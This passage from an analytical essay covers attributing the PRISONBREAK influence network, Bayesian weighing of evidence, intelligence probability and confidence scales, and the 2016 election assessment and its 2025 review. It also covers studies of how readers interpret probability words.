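In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to PRISONBREAK, their name for a network of more than 50 fake X accounts whose AI-assisted campaign urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, where Iran holds many political prisoners, between 11:17 and 12:18 on 23 June 2025. At 12:05 one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of the strike, which several news outlets republished as real.

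Researchers at Clemson University first picked out 37 accounts that posted at the same hours through X's web version, used stolen pictures that identified nobody, and shared identical strings of hashtags. All had joined in 2023, and almost all had stayed silent until January 2025. Fittarelli and colleagues later gave five strong indicators that the network was coordinated and fake. Four of them (the posting hours, the web version, the pictures and the long silence) had already been used to select the accounts, so they should count only once. The only new one was that about half the accounts had registered with the same unusual email domain. High confidence in coordination is still reasonable, because unconnected people would hardly share that domain and post identical hashtags.

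To identify the sponsor, they checked ten clues against three hypotheses. This is a shortened version of the Citizen Lab table:

| Clue | Israel | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance knowledge of Israeli strikes | Fits | Unclear | Doesn't fit |
| Posts timed to match the strikes | Fits | Unclear | Doesn't fit |
| Skilled use of AI video | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | Fits | Fits | Fits |
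| Calls for an uprising | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| Coordination with an openly pro-Israel account | Fits | Unclear | Doesn't fit |
| Activity began the day before President Trump's inauguration | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
| Posting hours match a Middle Eastern working day | Fits | Unclear | Fits some |
| Similar campaigns attributed to Israel | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Israel's foreign minister reposted the video | Fits | Unclear | Doesn't fit |

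Israel fits all ten, but they shouldn't be counted as ten separate clues. Persian and AI video fit every candidate, so they don't help distinguish between them. "Advance knowledge" is inferred from the timing of the posts, so the first two rows are one clue. The posting hours would suit anyone trying to reach Iranians while they were awake. News outlets shared the video because it looked real, and the foreign minister may have done the same.

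The timing is the best evidence. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike and before the last one. Fittarelli and colleagues concede that a professional team could conceivably have made it without advance notice, but they think advance knowledge is more likely. They are probably right, especially since a second, professionally edited video followed within an hour of the last strike. The timing is not proof, though, because 48 minutes is long enough to generate a short clip.

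The link to the pro-Israel account is weaker. Fittarelli and colleagues examined 83 accounts that had reposted one of its posts and judged that 70 were selling engagement. All 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. The pro-Israel account and PRISONBREAK may have had the same operator, or may only have bought engagement from the same seller. The pro-Israel account also posted its own AI video of the prison four minutes after PRISONBREAK posted one, which supports a link. Fittarelli and colleagues had medium confidence that the two were coordinated.

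The list of hypotheses is incomplete because it includes only governments. An Iranian exile group, or a rich supporter of one, would also want an uprising and write in Persian, and might well favour friendship with Israel. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2025), some PRISONBREAK accounts shared speeches by Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, as did a separate campaign that the Israeli press had exposed, but real monarchists share his speeches too. The timing is the main reason to suspect Israel rather than an exile group, unless someone in Israel tipped the group off.

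The ratings are also confusing if read as probabilities. Fittarelli and colleagues gave Israel a "high" likelihood, the United States "medium-high" and another government "low". Only one of the three can be the main sponsor, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. If Israel has 70%, the United States has at most 30%, which few people would call medium-high. The ratings make more sense as measures of how well each hypothesis fits the evidence.

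### Are the numbers invented?

Researchers can measure a text detector's likelihood ratio on thousands of documents, but there is no comparably large set of influence operations with known sponsors, so an analyst who gives the Evin Prison timing a ratio of 10 is making a judgment. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) also points out that Bayes' rule describes how one person should reason with her own probabilities, so a reader need not adopt an expert's ratio.

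The analyst can respond by trying a range of values and checking which conclusions survive. Suppose a sceptic and a supporter of the Israel hypothesis each fill in their own numbers for PRISONBREAK, comparing Israel with all other sponsors together:

| | Sceptic | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds for Israel | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 |
| Timing of the Evin Prison posts | 5 | 50 |
| Link to the pro-Israel account | 1.5 | 4 |
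| All other clues together | 1 | 2 |
| Probability that Israel was the sponsor | 65% | over 99% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but both people would conclude that Israel was probably responsible. They would disagree about whether it was almost certain, so an analyst shouldn't say it was. Neither could tell whether an Israeli agency or a contractor was responsible, because none of the clues distinguishes between the two.

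If the sceptic lowered the timing ratio from 5 to 2, her answer would fall to 43%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how easily an outsider could have had the video ready in 48 minutes, which somebody could test. Trying a range of values does not help if both people have left out the real sponsor or counted the same clue twice.

### Words for the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists often lack good data too, and have rules for how precise to be. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance, an expert with a large, relevant dataset should give the likelihood ratio as a number. An expert with limited data should give a range, such as between ten and one hundred, along with a verbal equivalent. An expert relying only on experience should describe the strength of the evidence in words and acknowledge that other experts might disagree. Most evidence about who sponsors an influence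 operation falls into this last category.

The words used to describe likelihood ratios come from scales that grew out of a 1987 proposal by Ian Evett. According to SWGDAM, an American working group on DNA analysis, he sorted the ratios into limited, moderate, strong and very strong support. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Communicating uncertainty* gives an example in which a ratio between 10 and 100 counts as "moderate support".

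The label "moderate support" describes only the strength of the evidence, so it sounds weak beside the 94% probability for country X. The three clues had a combined ratio of 60, but if the odds for X had started at 1 to 99, the same clues would have produced a probability of 38%. Treating the strength of the evidence as the probability of the claim is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The Regulator also warns against turning a phrase back into a number, so a reader who sees "moderate support" should not enter 50 into Bayes' rule.

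A verbal label also needs to state which alternative explanation the evidence is being compared against. The timing in the Evin Prison case might be strong support for attributing the operation to Israel rather than to an exile group with no inside information, but only limited support for Israel over the United States, which might have known about the strike in advance.

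## Official standards for stating probability and confidence

A forensic scientist's verbal scale describes the strength of a piece of evidence. Intelligence analysts also need words for the probability that their conclusion is true, and since the 1960s they have tried to agree on what those words mean. The result is estimative language, standard terms such as "likely" that each stand for a range of percentages. American analysts also rate their confidence in a judgment, which has caused them much more trouble. Organisations that investigate influence operations have borrowed both the probability terms and the confidence ratings.

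### Kent's table and the 1976 trial

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that wrote national intelligence estimates, described how differently people interpret words for probability in a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability". In 1951 his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

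Kent's remedy was a table of fixed meanings, reproduced in *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014). "Almost certain" meant 93% (±6 percentage points), "probable" meant 75% (±12), "chances about even" meant 50% (±10), "probably not" meant 30% (±10), and "almost certainly not" meant 7% (±5). The ranges left gaps, so a 15% chance had no phrase. Kent called people who liked such tables "mathematicians" and those who preferred to choose their own words "poets".

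The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the American military, later tried the mathematicians' approach. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defence secretary, had complained about vague phrases such as "it is believed". Daniel Graham and Samuel Wilson, generals who each led the DIA in the mid-1970s, thought that analysts should be able to give percentages if weather forecasters could. In January 1976 the agency began marking judgments in some of its reports with a percentage for the probability that the judgment was right and a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources.

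The DIA asked 750 readers about the trial, and 128 replied. Most of those who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. Readers who liked the trial may have been more inclined to answer, so the survey is weak evidence about the other 622. In July 1976 the agency extended the percentages to every major judgment in one series of reports and dropped the letters.

The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably for about two more years. Marchio found no definitive explanation for its end but suggested several reasons. Ellsworth and Wilson, who had supported the practice, left in 1977. Eugene Tighe, who became director that September, had earlier doubted that quantifying uncertainty was possible or useful. Some analysts feared that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the reports, blamed poor training and the agency's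 failure to track whether its judgments proved right.

The lack of tracking was the more serious problem, because without it nobody could check the analysts' calibration. The worry about false precision is weaker, because "probable" can rest on the same hunch as a number, and readers will attach a number to it anyway, as the State Department official did in 1951. An analyst who isn't sure of 70% can also give a range.

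### Intelligence Community Directive 203

Most analysts kept expressing probability in words, usually without an agreed meaning. The October 2002 estimate that wrongly described Iraq's weapons programmes attached confidence levels to its judgments but didn't explain them. After that failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress ordered the American intelligence agencies in 2004 to check whether their reports properly expressed uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 set rules for analysis across the agencies in 2007.

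The 2015 version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives analysts two sets of words for the same seven bands:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
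| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts should use only one set of terms. If they mix the two sets, the report must include a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

In the earlier example of a chain of claims, the probability fell from 96% for the operators' country to 77% for a state contractor and 54% for government direction. In the directive's terms, these are "almost certain", "likely" and a "roughly even chance". Giving each claim its own term would stop a reader from applying "almost certain" to the government's role.

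The bands also discard information. Probabilities of 56% and 79% are both "likely", although the odds are about 1.3 to 1 and nearly 4 to 1 respectively. An analyst with good reason to choose one figure over the other would tell the reader more by giving the number as well.

The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the network is very likely Russian" breaks this rule. The analyst could instead write, "The network is very likely Russian. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because only one platform has shared its account records."

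The directive asks analysts to explain both the likelihood and their confidence in the basis for it, but the same-sentence rule still allows a statement such as "we have high confidence that Russia ran the network", which gives no probability. Readers then have to guess whether "high confidence" means 70% or 99%.

The directive applies only to American intelligence agencies and exempts purely law-enforcement information, so an American prosecutor who charges propagandists doesn't have to use the seven bands. OpenAI doesn't have to use them either, so when it judged that the Burke Institute accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, it didn't necessarily mean a probability of 80–95%.

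The seven bands appear to be unchanged since 2015. Of two later technical amendments, one reorganised the ombuds office that handles analysts' concerns about bias, and the other requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *IC Analytic Standards*, the Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023. The directive remains on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, which carries a notice that all such policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction". An unofficial list kept by the Federation of American Scientists shows amendments to other directives in 2025 but none to this one. This is only weak evidence that the directive hasn't changed, because the list also omits the two technical amendments.

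### British and NATO scales

Britain has its own "probability yardstick" for government analysts, and NATO's 2016 doctrine on intelligence procedures includes a third scale. The table compares them with Kent's figures.

| Term | Kent | United States | Britain | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–40% ("probably not") | 20–45% | 25–35% | 10–40% |
| Even chance | 40–60% | 45–55% | No such term | 40–60% |
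| Likely | 63–87% ("probable") | 55–80% | 55–75% | 60–90% |
| Very or highly likely | No such term | 80–95% | 80–90% | Over 90% |
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% or more | No such term |

Suppose analysts agree that there is an 85% chance that a campaign came from Russia. An American analyst would call this "very likely", a British analyst "highly likely", and an analyst using NATO's scale "likely". If a NATO report copied the British phrase, a reader using NATO's scale would conclude that the probability was over 90%.

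The scales differ even more at the low end. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the American scale, "highly unlikely" on the British yardstick and "unlikely" on NATO's scale. The British yardstick also has gaps between its bands. Smith and colleagues quote its range for "unlikely" as 25–35%, and the next term up, "realistic possibility", starts at 40%. The gaps prevent neighbouring terms from sharing a boundary, as American terms do at 20% and 80%, but they leave an analyst who puts the probability at 37% without a term for it.

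No scale is clearly better than the others, since the cut-off points are conventions. Confusion arises when a probability word appears without its percentages. A joint attribution by several governments could avoid this by printing the percentages next to the words. This would also help readers who have never seen the scales, since experiments show that they attach their own numbers to the words.

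### The trouble with confidence levels

Kent's essay didn't discuss confidence levels. In the 1950s, analysts used "confidence" mainly for estimated quantities such as Soviet industrial production, where it worked much like a margin of error. The word later came to describe how well the evidence supported a judgment, but usage was inconsistent. In 1984, for example, an intelligence committee on weapons and space systems produced a "Confidence Level Table" that matched words for likelihood with numerical probabilities.

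From 2005, the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments by the American agencies, added an explanatory box to its estimates. Marchio reproduces the definitions:

- *High confidence* generally means that the judgment rests on high-quality information, or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment, or both. The judgment can still be wrong.
- *Moderate confidence* means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating.
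- *Low confidence* means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

A paper from the National Intelligence University, a college for American intelligence staff, criticised how the agencies used these levels. Its information goes up to April 2019, and ODNI (2024) released it after a freedom of information request. The paper said the 2007 directive told analysts to state their confidence without defining the levels. Most agencies adopted the same three levels but applied different criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Two agencies with the same evidence could report different levels of confidence just because their criteria differed.

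Senior officials who read the reports were confused too, especially when a sentence contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. Their complaints led Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, to issue guidance in 2013 that separated the two. The 2015 directive adopted this separation as the same-sentence rule. It also lists factors that may affect confidence, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, but still doesn't define high, moderate or low. The National Intelligence University paper reports that the confusion continued after 2015, and that "moderate" had apparently become the default for most reports.

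Putting the two ratings in separate sentences can't make them fully independent, because much of the same evidence determines both. The paper illustrates this with two invented countries. An analyst could sensibly say "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence. It would make no sense to say "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with low confidence, since an analyst with poor evidence has no reason to be almost certain. Around 50%, however, confidence can be high or low. An analyst could give even odds because she has excellent evidence on both sides or because she has none, and a confidence level would let the reader distinguish these cases.

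The paper offers four options:

1. *Reinforce* the levels by keeping them and writing clearer common guidance. The agencies would first test the guidance, and would have to be willing to abandon it if it failed.
2. *Refine* the levels by rebuilding the idea behind them. The paper notes that confidence levels come from statistics, and that analysts may have carried them over to qualitative judgments without the calculations that made them meaningful.
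3. *Replace* them with another way of conveying uncertainty.
4. *Do nothing*.

The first option works only if the underlying idea is sound, and the paper suggests that it may not be. Clearer definitions would still help agencies mean the same thing by "high", but they wouldn't remove the overlap with probability. The directive's wording on confidence hasn't changed since the paper appeared, so in that respect the agencies have so far chosen the fourth option.

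*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026), a preprint from the methodology lab of Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposes using confidence to help set the probability. The analyst starts with the base rate and then moves towards her own view of the case. The better her evidence and expertise, and the more predictable the matter, the further she may move.

A weighted average is one simple way to combine probability and confidence in a single number. Suppose 20% of similar campaigns came from country X, but from her reading of this case the analyst puts the probability at 90%. If she is confident enough to give her own estimate a weight of 0.8, the result is 20 + 0.8 × 70, or 76%. With a weight of 0.3, it is 41%. Weak evidence then can't produce an "almost certain" judgment unless the base rate is itself very high or very low.

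The average counts the base rate twice if the analyst already took it into account when she arrived at 90%. The final 41% also doesn't show whether the evidence was thin or there was good evidence on both sides, so a reader deciding whether to wait for more information would still want an explanation.

### Confidence scales in influence attribution

Microsoft's 2023 attribution model has three confidence levels, with definitions taken almost word for word from the National Intelligence Council's box. Microsoft cites a November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme as the source. The model therefore resembles American practice in 2007, before the directive had percentages or the rule against stating probability and confidence in the same sentence. Microsoft tells its analysts to use terms such as "probably" and "likely" but doesn't give numbers for them or ask analysts to state probability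 and confidence separately.

Smith and colleagues went further and converted confidence levels into numbers. Their comparison table equates "high confidence" with "likely" (60–79) and "moderate confidence" with an "even chance" (40–59). An analyst with moderate confidence in an attribution would then believe that it is about as likely to be false as true. The National Intelligence Council's definition doesn't imply that, because information can be credible, plausible and uncorroborated and still make a claim 85% probable.

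The table also gives Microsoft's scheme five levels, from "very low" to "very high", while the text beside it correctly describes three. The column labelled with Kent's name doesn't match his figures either. Kent counted an 85% chance as "probable", but the table puts it in the top band with "almost certain".

These errors could change what people believe about a real campaign. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that Iran ran a network, but rates her confidence as moderate because the claim rests on one very good source. A colleague records the moderate confidence as 50 in a shared database. An analyst at another organisation, using the same table, reads 50 as an even chance that Iran ran the network and drops the attribution, although nobody has disputed the evidence.

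The study's general advice is better than its table. Smith and colleagues recommend that each organisation define every grade on whatever scale it uses. They also recommend rating the parts of a network separately, because an analyst may have high confidence that a government runs its official account but only low confidence that it runs the anonymous accounts that repeat its posts. Both suggestions would work with separate scales for probability and confidence.

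### The 2016 election assessment

The best-known dispute over a confidence level in an influence case concerns Russia's campaign during the 2016 American presidential election. In December 2016 President Obama asked the intelligence agencies to assess what Russia had done. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, attributed a campaign to President Putin. They judged that he wanted to undermine public faith in American democracy, that he wanted to discredit Hillary Clinton and damage her potential presidency, and that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win.

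The agencies had high confidence in the first two aims. For the third, the CIA and FBI had high confidence and the NSA had moderate confidence. According to the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference*, completed by the agency's own analysts in June 2025, the first draft combined all three aims in one finding. At the only coordination meeting, the NSA and a few other participants objected that the third had few sources and no corroboration, and that a different conclusion was possible. The drafters then separated it from the other two.

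The 2025 reviewers sided with the NSA, finding "moderate" confidence more consistent with Directive 203. The assessment had stressed a single highly classified CIA report in support of the "aspired" judgment, but under its own annex, high confidence generally required good information from multiple sources. The reviewers' conclusion was a reasonable reading of the annex, but the directive itself doesn't define "moderate" or "high". The National Intelligence Council's older definition of high confidence didn't require multiple sources, so the CIA and FBI could have used it to defend "high" with one excellent report.

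The reviewers did not dispute the quality or credibility of the key report. They checked the raw intelligence behind it and concluded that the report had represented a disputed clause accurately, and that the assessment's interpretation of the clause fitted that intelligence best. But the clause was ambiguous, and a senior CIA officer remarked that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers thought the drafters should have explained more clearly how uncertain the information about Putin's intentions was.

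Without that report, the case for the third aim depended mostly on public statements by Russian officials, coverage in state media and most analysts' inference that, in a two-person race, hurting Clinton meant helping Trump. The reviewers called this inference plausible, but if the Kremlin expected Clinton to win, it might have attacked her just as hard to weaken her as president, which was part of the second aim. The attacks are therefore strong evidence for the second aim but weaker evidence for the third. The drafters also left out some credible reporting that suggested Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

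The "aspired" judgment also looked worse because it cited the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia compiled by a former British intelligence officer. The FBI insisted on including the dossier, CIA managers objected, and the agency heads settled on a two-page annex with a disclaimer that the assessment's conclusions didn't rely on it. But the main text still listed the annex as the fourth point in support of the judgment. The unverified claims could hardly raise the judgment's probability, and citing them gave sceptics a reason to dismiss the better evidence.

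The drafters had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. Most of the people who reviewed it first saw the key report at the coordination meeting or just before it. The agency heads excluded the DIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau. The reviewers nevertheless called the overall assessment defensible and praised much of its work, including its 173 intelligence reports and clear statements of confidence.

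Nobody published a probability for the "aspired" judgment, so outsiders can't tell how far the agencies disagreed. Analysts at the NSA and the CIA may both have thought it, for example, 85% probable that Putin wanted Trump to win, and differed only in their confidence in that estimate. Or the NSA's analysts may have thought it less probable, as their remark about an alternative conclusion suggests. Smith and colleagues' table would put the NSA at 40–59% and the CIA at 60–79%, but neither agency gave those figures. The agencies could have settled the question by each stating its probability in one sentence and the basis for it in the next.

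### The politics of the 2025 review

John Ratcliffe, whom Trump had appointed to run the CIA, ordered the review in May 2025 and asked for particular attention to the "aspired" judgment. The CIA didn't coordinate the result with the other agencies. Much of the criticism was of John Brennan, who had led the CIA in 2016. According to the reviewers, one working day before analysts met to coordinate the text, Brennan told staff that the agency heads agreed on Russia's intent. Two senior CIA officials responsible for Russia asked him to remove the "aspired" judgment, which they considered weakly supported and unnecessary, but he kept it.

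The Justice Department has since been investigating Brennan. According to the CBS News report *Former CIA Director John Brennan sues Justice Dept., Trump officials* (Rosen and Lynch, 2026), one criminal inquiry concerns allegations that he lied to Congress in 2023 about the 2016 assessment. Another is examining whether Obama and Biden administration officials conspired to keep Trump out of office. In July 2026 Brennan sued to make the government preserve its records, and his lawyers argued that prosecutors were singling him out vindictively. By September they expected charges in both cases, according to *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases* (Deese, 2026).

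This setting is a good reason to be careful with the parts of the review that suited the administration, such as the account of Brennan's motives, but a weaker reason to reject the finding on confidence. The NSA had objected to "high" in 2016, when Obama was still president. The reviewers also reached several conclusions that did not help Trump, including that the key report was credible and that the assessment as a whole was defensible. If they had simply wanted to discredit the 2016 work, the obvious approach would have been to dispute those two points first.

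Brennan and James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence in 2016, replied in the New York Times in July 2025 that the Steele dossier had not been a source for the assessment's conclusions. That answers the suggestion that the conclusions came from the dossier, but not the reviewers' narrower objection that the text listed it as support.

The Senate Intelligence Committee, then under Republican control, had also examined the disagreement over confidence, and in 2018 it found the difference between the agencies reasonable and openly debated. The committee later concluded firmly that Russia had interfered. PBS News' *Senate panel finds Russia interfered in the 2016 U.S. election* (2020) reported that it deliberately left open whether Trump's campaign had coordinated with Russia. The "aspired" judgment doesn't settle that either, because Putin could have wanted Trump to win whether or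 not anyone in the campaign cooperated.

The review may make analysts more careful about using the word "high", but the political pressure around it could also make them reluctant to publish uncomfortable attributions at all. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence staff are learning to keep quiet because of firings and withdrawn security clearances. A standard for expressing uncertainty can't do much about that, because it applies only to judgments that analysts are willing to write down.

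Writers outside government often omit the confidence levels. *The Unhidden Hand* (Curlee, 2026), a commentary on the tenth anniversary of the campaign, states all three of Russia's aims as fact, including helping to elect Trump, and gives no confidence level for any of them.

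## How readers understand probability words, confidence levels and AI labels

Readers can misunderstand an official judgment even when they see all its qualifications. Psychologists test this by showing people a sentence containing a word such as "likely" and asking what probability the author meant. Most of these sentences have been about wars, climate change, share prices and insurgents, so the studies offer only indirect evidence of how people would read "very likely originated in Russia" in a takedown report.

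### Four ways of showing the same scale

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, understood terms from Directive 203. Each person read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, including a judgement that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating. "Very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" each appeared in two sentences. After every sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the sentence's authors had in mind.

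The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats:

| What the reader saw | People | Best estimates inside the official range | Overlap with the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 236 | 59% | 32% |
| The word, with a link to the scale | 231 | 64% | 39% |
| The word, with its range in a pop-up | 225 | 65% | 40% |
| The word, with its range in brackets | 232 | 82% | 66% |

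The last column compares the reader's whole range with the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

This measure penalises precise readers, since an answer of 10–15% scores only 33% even though it lies entirely within the official range. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021) re-analysed the data, scoring readers only on the share of their own range that fell inside the official one. Scores rose in all four formats, and the brackets kept their advantage.

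The link and the pop-up did little because people ignored them. Only 47% of people given a link to the scale clicked on it, and those who did clicked for an average of two of the eight sentences. The pop-up did no better, even though the instructions pointed it out. An intelligence agency that explains its terms in a box at the front of a report, or a company that explains them on another web page, probably can't count on readers to look either.

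Even when the sentence included the range, 18% of best estimates fell outside it. Some participants may have been careless, and others may have thought the writers meant something else. The participants had earlier signed up to hear about a research project, so they were probably more interested in the task than the average newspaper reader.

### Words that drift

Readers interpret words at the ends of the scale as closer to the middle than the directive intends, so "almost certain" sounds less certain and "almost no chance" sounds more probable. They also disagree more about negative words than positive ones. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of the best estimates, a measure of how widely they spread, was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" but 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Readers' beliefs will therefore vary more when an analyst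 calls a government's involvement "unlikely" than when the analyst calls it "likely".

Intelligence analysts have similar trouble. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015), 34 Canadian analysts rated how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted eight common terms. The best-fitting probability averaged 83% for "very likely" and 84% for "almost certainly", though the American scale puts these terms in separate bands. If one agency called an operation "very likely" Russian and another called it "almost certainly" Russian, readers like these analysts would see no disagreement.

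Ho and colleagues then used the Canadians' answers to draw up a new scale, giving each probability to the term that fitted it best. When they tested it on 27 British analysts, the analysts' readings fell inside the new scale's ranges 79% of the time, against 53% for the American scale and 56% for the one British defence intelligence used. They had also tried the approach on the climate reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. British and Australian readers' interpretations fell inside the panel's official ranges about a quarter of the time, even with access to its table, and inside ranges based on American readers' answers 41–50% of the time.

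Part of this gain arises because the new scale has wider ranges at its ends, so readers' interpretations are more likely to fall inside them. The American scale allows only 1–5% for its lowest term and 95–99% for its highest. A scale with just two terms, one for each side of 50%, would score better still but give readers very little information. Still, the result shows that a committee can't give a word a narrow meaning just by publishing a table.

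The experiment closest in form to an attribution is in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025). In it, 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets saw a chart of people linked to an insurgent group. Each link was labelled with a term such as "highly likely", and participants estimated the probability that the person belonged to the group. The terms came from the British yardstick, so the table compares the typical answer for each term with the middle of its British range.

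| Term | Median Dutch reading | Middle of the British range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 30% | 2.5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% | 15% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 45% |
| Likely | 70% | 65% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 97.5% |

The typical reader understood most of the terms as intended, though individuals still differed a lot. The exception was "remote chance", which readers badly misunderstood. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 65%, and the median was three times that for "highly unlikely", even though the British scale ranks "remote chance" as the less probable of the two. The participants were reading in a second language, as many people do when NATO or the EU publishes an assessment in English.

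Dhami and colleagues also replaced the words with lines of varying darkness or thickness. Readers disagreed about the lines as much as about the words, and about a fifth of readers didn't read a darker line as a higher probability.

The misreading of "realistic possibility" was more dangerous, because the British definition puts the probability at 50% or lower, while the median Dutch reading was above 50%. If a British analyst wrote that there was a realistic possibility of Chinese involvement, meaning that it was no more likely than not, a typical participant in this study would have concluded that China was probably involved.

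"Realistic possibility" confuses native speakers too. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people made over 150,000 judgments about probability phrases, and this phrase had the highest variance. Its official meaning has also changed, so readers who try to remember the definition may remember the wrong one. Kucharski gives it as 40–50%, while the older defence scale in Ho and colleagues' comparison had 25–50%.

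People who volunteer for a quiz about probability are not typical of the general public, who may disagree even more. Quiz takers also favoured round numbers. More than half of their estimates were multiples of ten, and almost a third ended in five. An analyst who chooses between 72% and 74% is making a distinction that few readers would make themselves.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), a review of the research, reports that literature reviews generally find that each person uses a probability word consistently, while other studies dispute this because context changes how people read a word. In the Dutch experiment, people who saw the same term twice gave the same answer 84% of the time, but both instances were on one chart, so participants could look back at their earlier answer.

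### Words, numbers or both

If numbers in brackets help so much, analysts could drop the words. The 2021 re-analysis supports this and describes an experiment with 1,202 people that compared the options. Participants first read NATO's scale, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then read an invented intelligence judgment about 1,000 displaced civilians. One group saw the word, another the word with its range, and a third only the range.

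The median reading of both "unlikely" and "likely" was about 50% among people who saw only the words, even though they had just read the scale. People who saw numerical ranges could tell the two terms apart, and the range worked as well alone as with the word.

The collapse to 50% looks worse than it would be for most attributions. The judgment was that half of the civilians would survive, or die, which may have led people to answer 50%. The other groups also read about half of the civilians, so the numbers did help. But when Wintle and colleagues asked what the terms meant outside any sentence, the average answers were 22% for "unlikely" and 75% for "likely".

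Some readers may not turn probability words into numbers. In the words-only group, 11% of participants gave 50% as their lowest, highest and best estimate, compared with 0.3% in each of the other two groups. This answer probably means "I don't know".

Dropping the words would also remove an ambiguity in the bracketed format. In "likely (55–80%)", the range defines "likely" and is the same for every claim the analyst calls likely, but a reader could easily take it for the margin of error on this particular claim. According to the re-analysis, a range without a word could give that margin, so an analyst who was sure that the probability lay between 70% and 75% could say so.

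Readers can also combine claims more precisely when probabilities are given as numbers. Suppose an attribution depends on two steps, where the first is "likely" and the second is "likely" if the first is true. On the American scale, the probability that both are true lies anywhere from 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%, to 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%, which spans "unlikely" to "likely". If the analyst gives each step 75%, the combined probability is 56%. Dhami and colleagues cite research in which analysts combined verbal probabilities by guesswork and were less accurate as a result.

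Wintle and colleagues found that people with better number skills interpreted probability words with official definitions more accurately (a correlation of 0.25). Organisations often say they prefer words because some readers are bad at arithmetic, but the evidence doesn't support this reason very well, since those readers also tend to have more trouble with the words.

### The advice hidden in a word

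Probability words also draw attention to different outcomes. "There is some chance" emphasizes that something could happen, and "it is doubtful" emphasizes that it might not, even if both mean 25%. Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same probability.

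Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how expressing a probability in words or numbers affects a forecaster's reputation. They asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser described a substantial rise as "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it about a 20% or 70% chance. Participants imagined acting on the forecast, learned how the shares had performed, and rated the adviser's accuracy, trustworthiness and responsibility for the outcome.

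When advisers gave a low probability that the shares would rise, people thought better of the one who had said "20%" than the one who had said "unlikely" if the shares rose, and the reverse if they fell. After high forecasts, the choice between words and numbers made no difference, whether the shares rose or fell. A second experiment with 601 people, using 25% and 75%, gave the same results.

Collins and Mandel favour the explanation that people hear "unlikely" as advice not to buy, then reward or punish the adviser according to how the advice turned out. "20%" is a less obvious recommendation, so people reward or punish the adviser less for it. In the second experiment, participants did say that words conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly.

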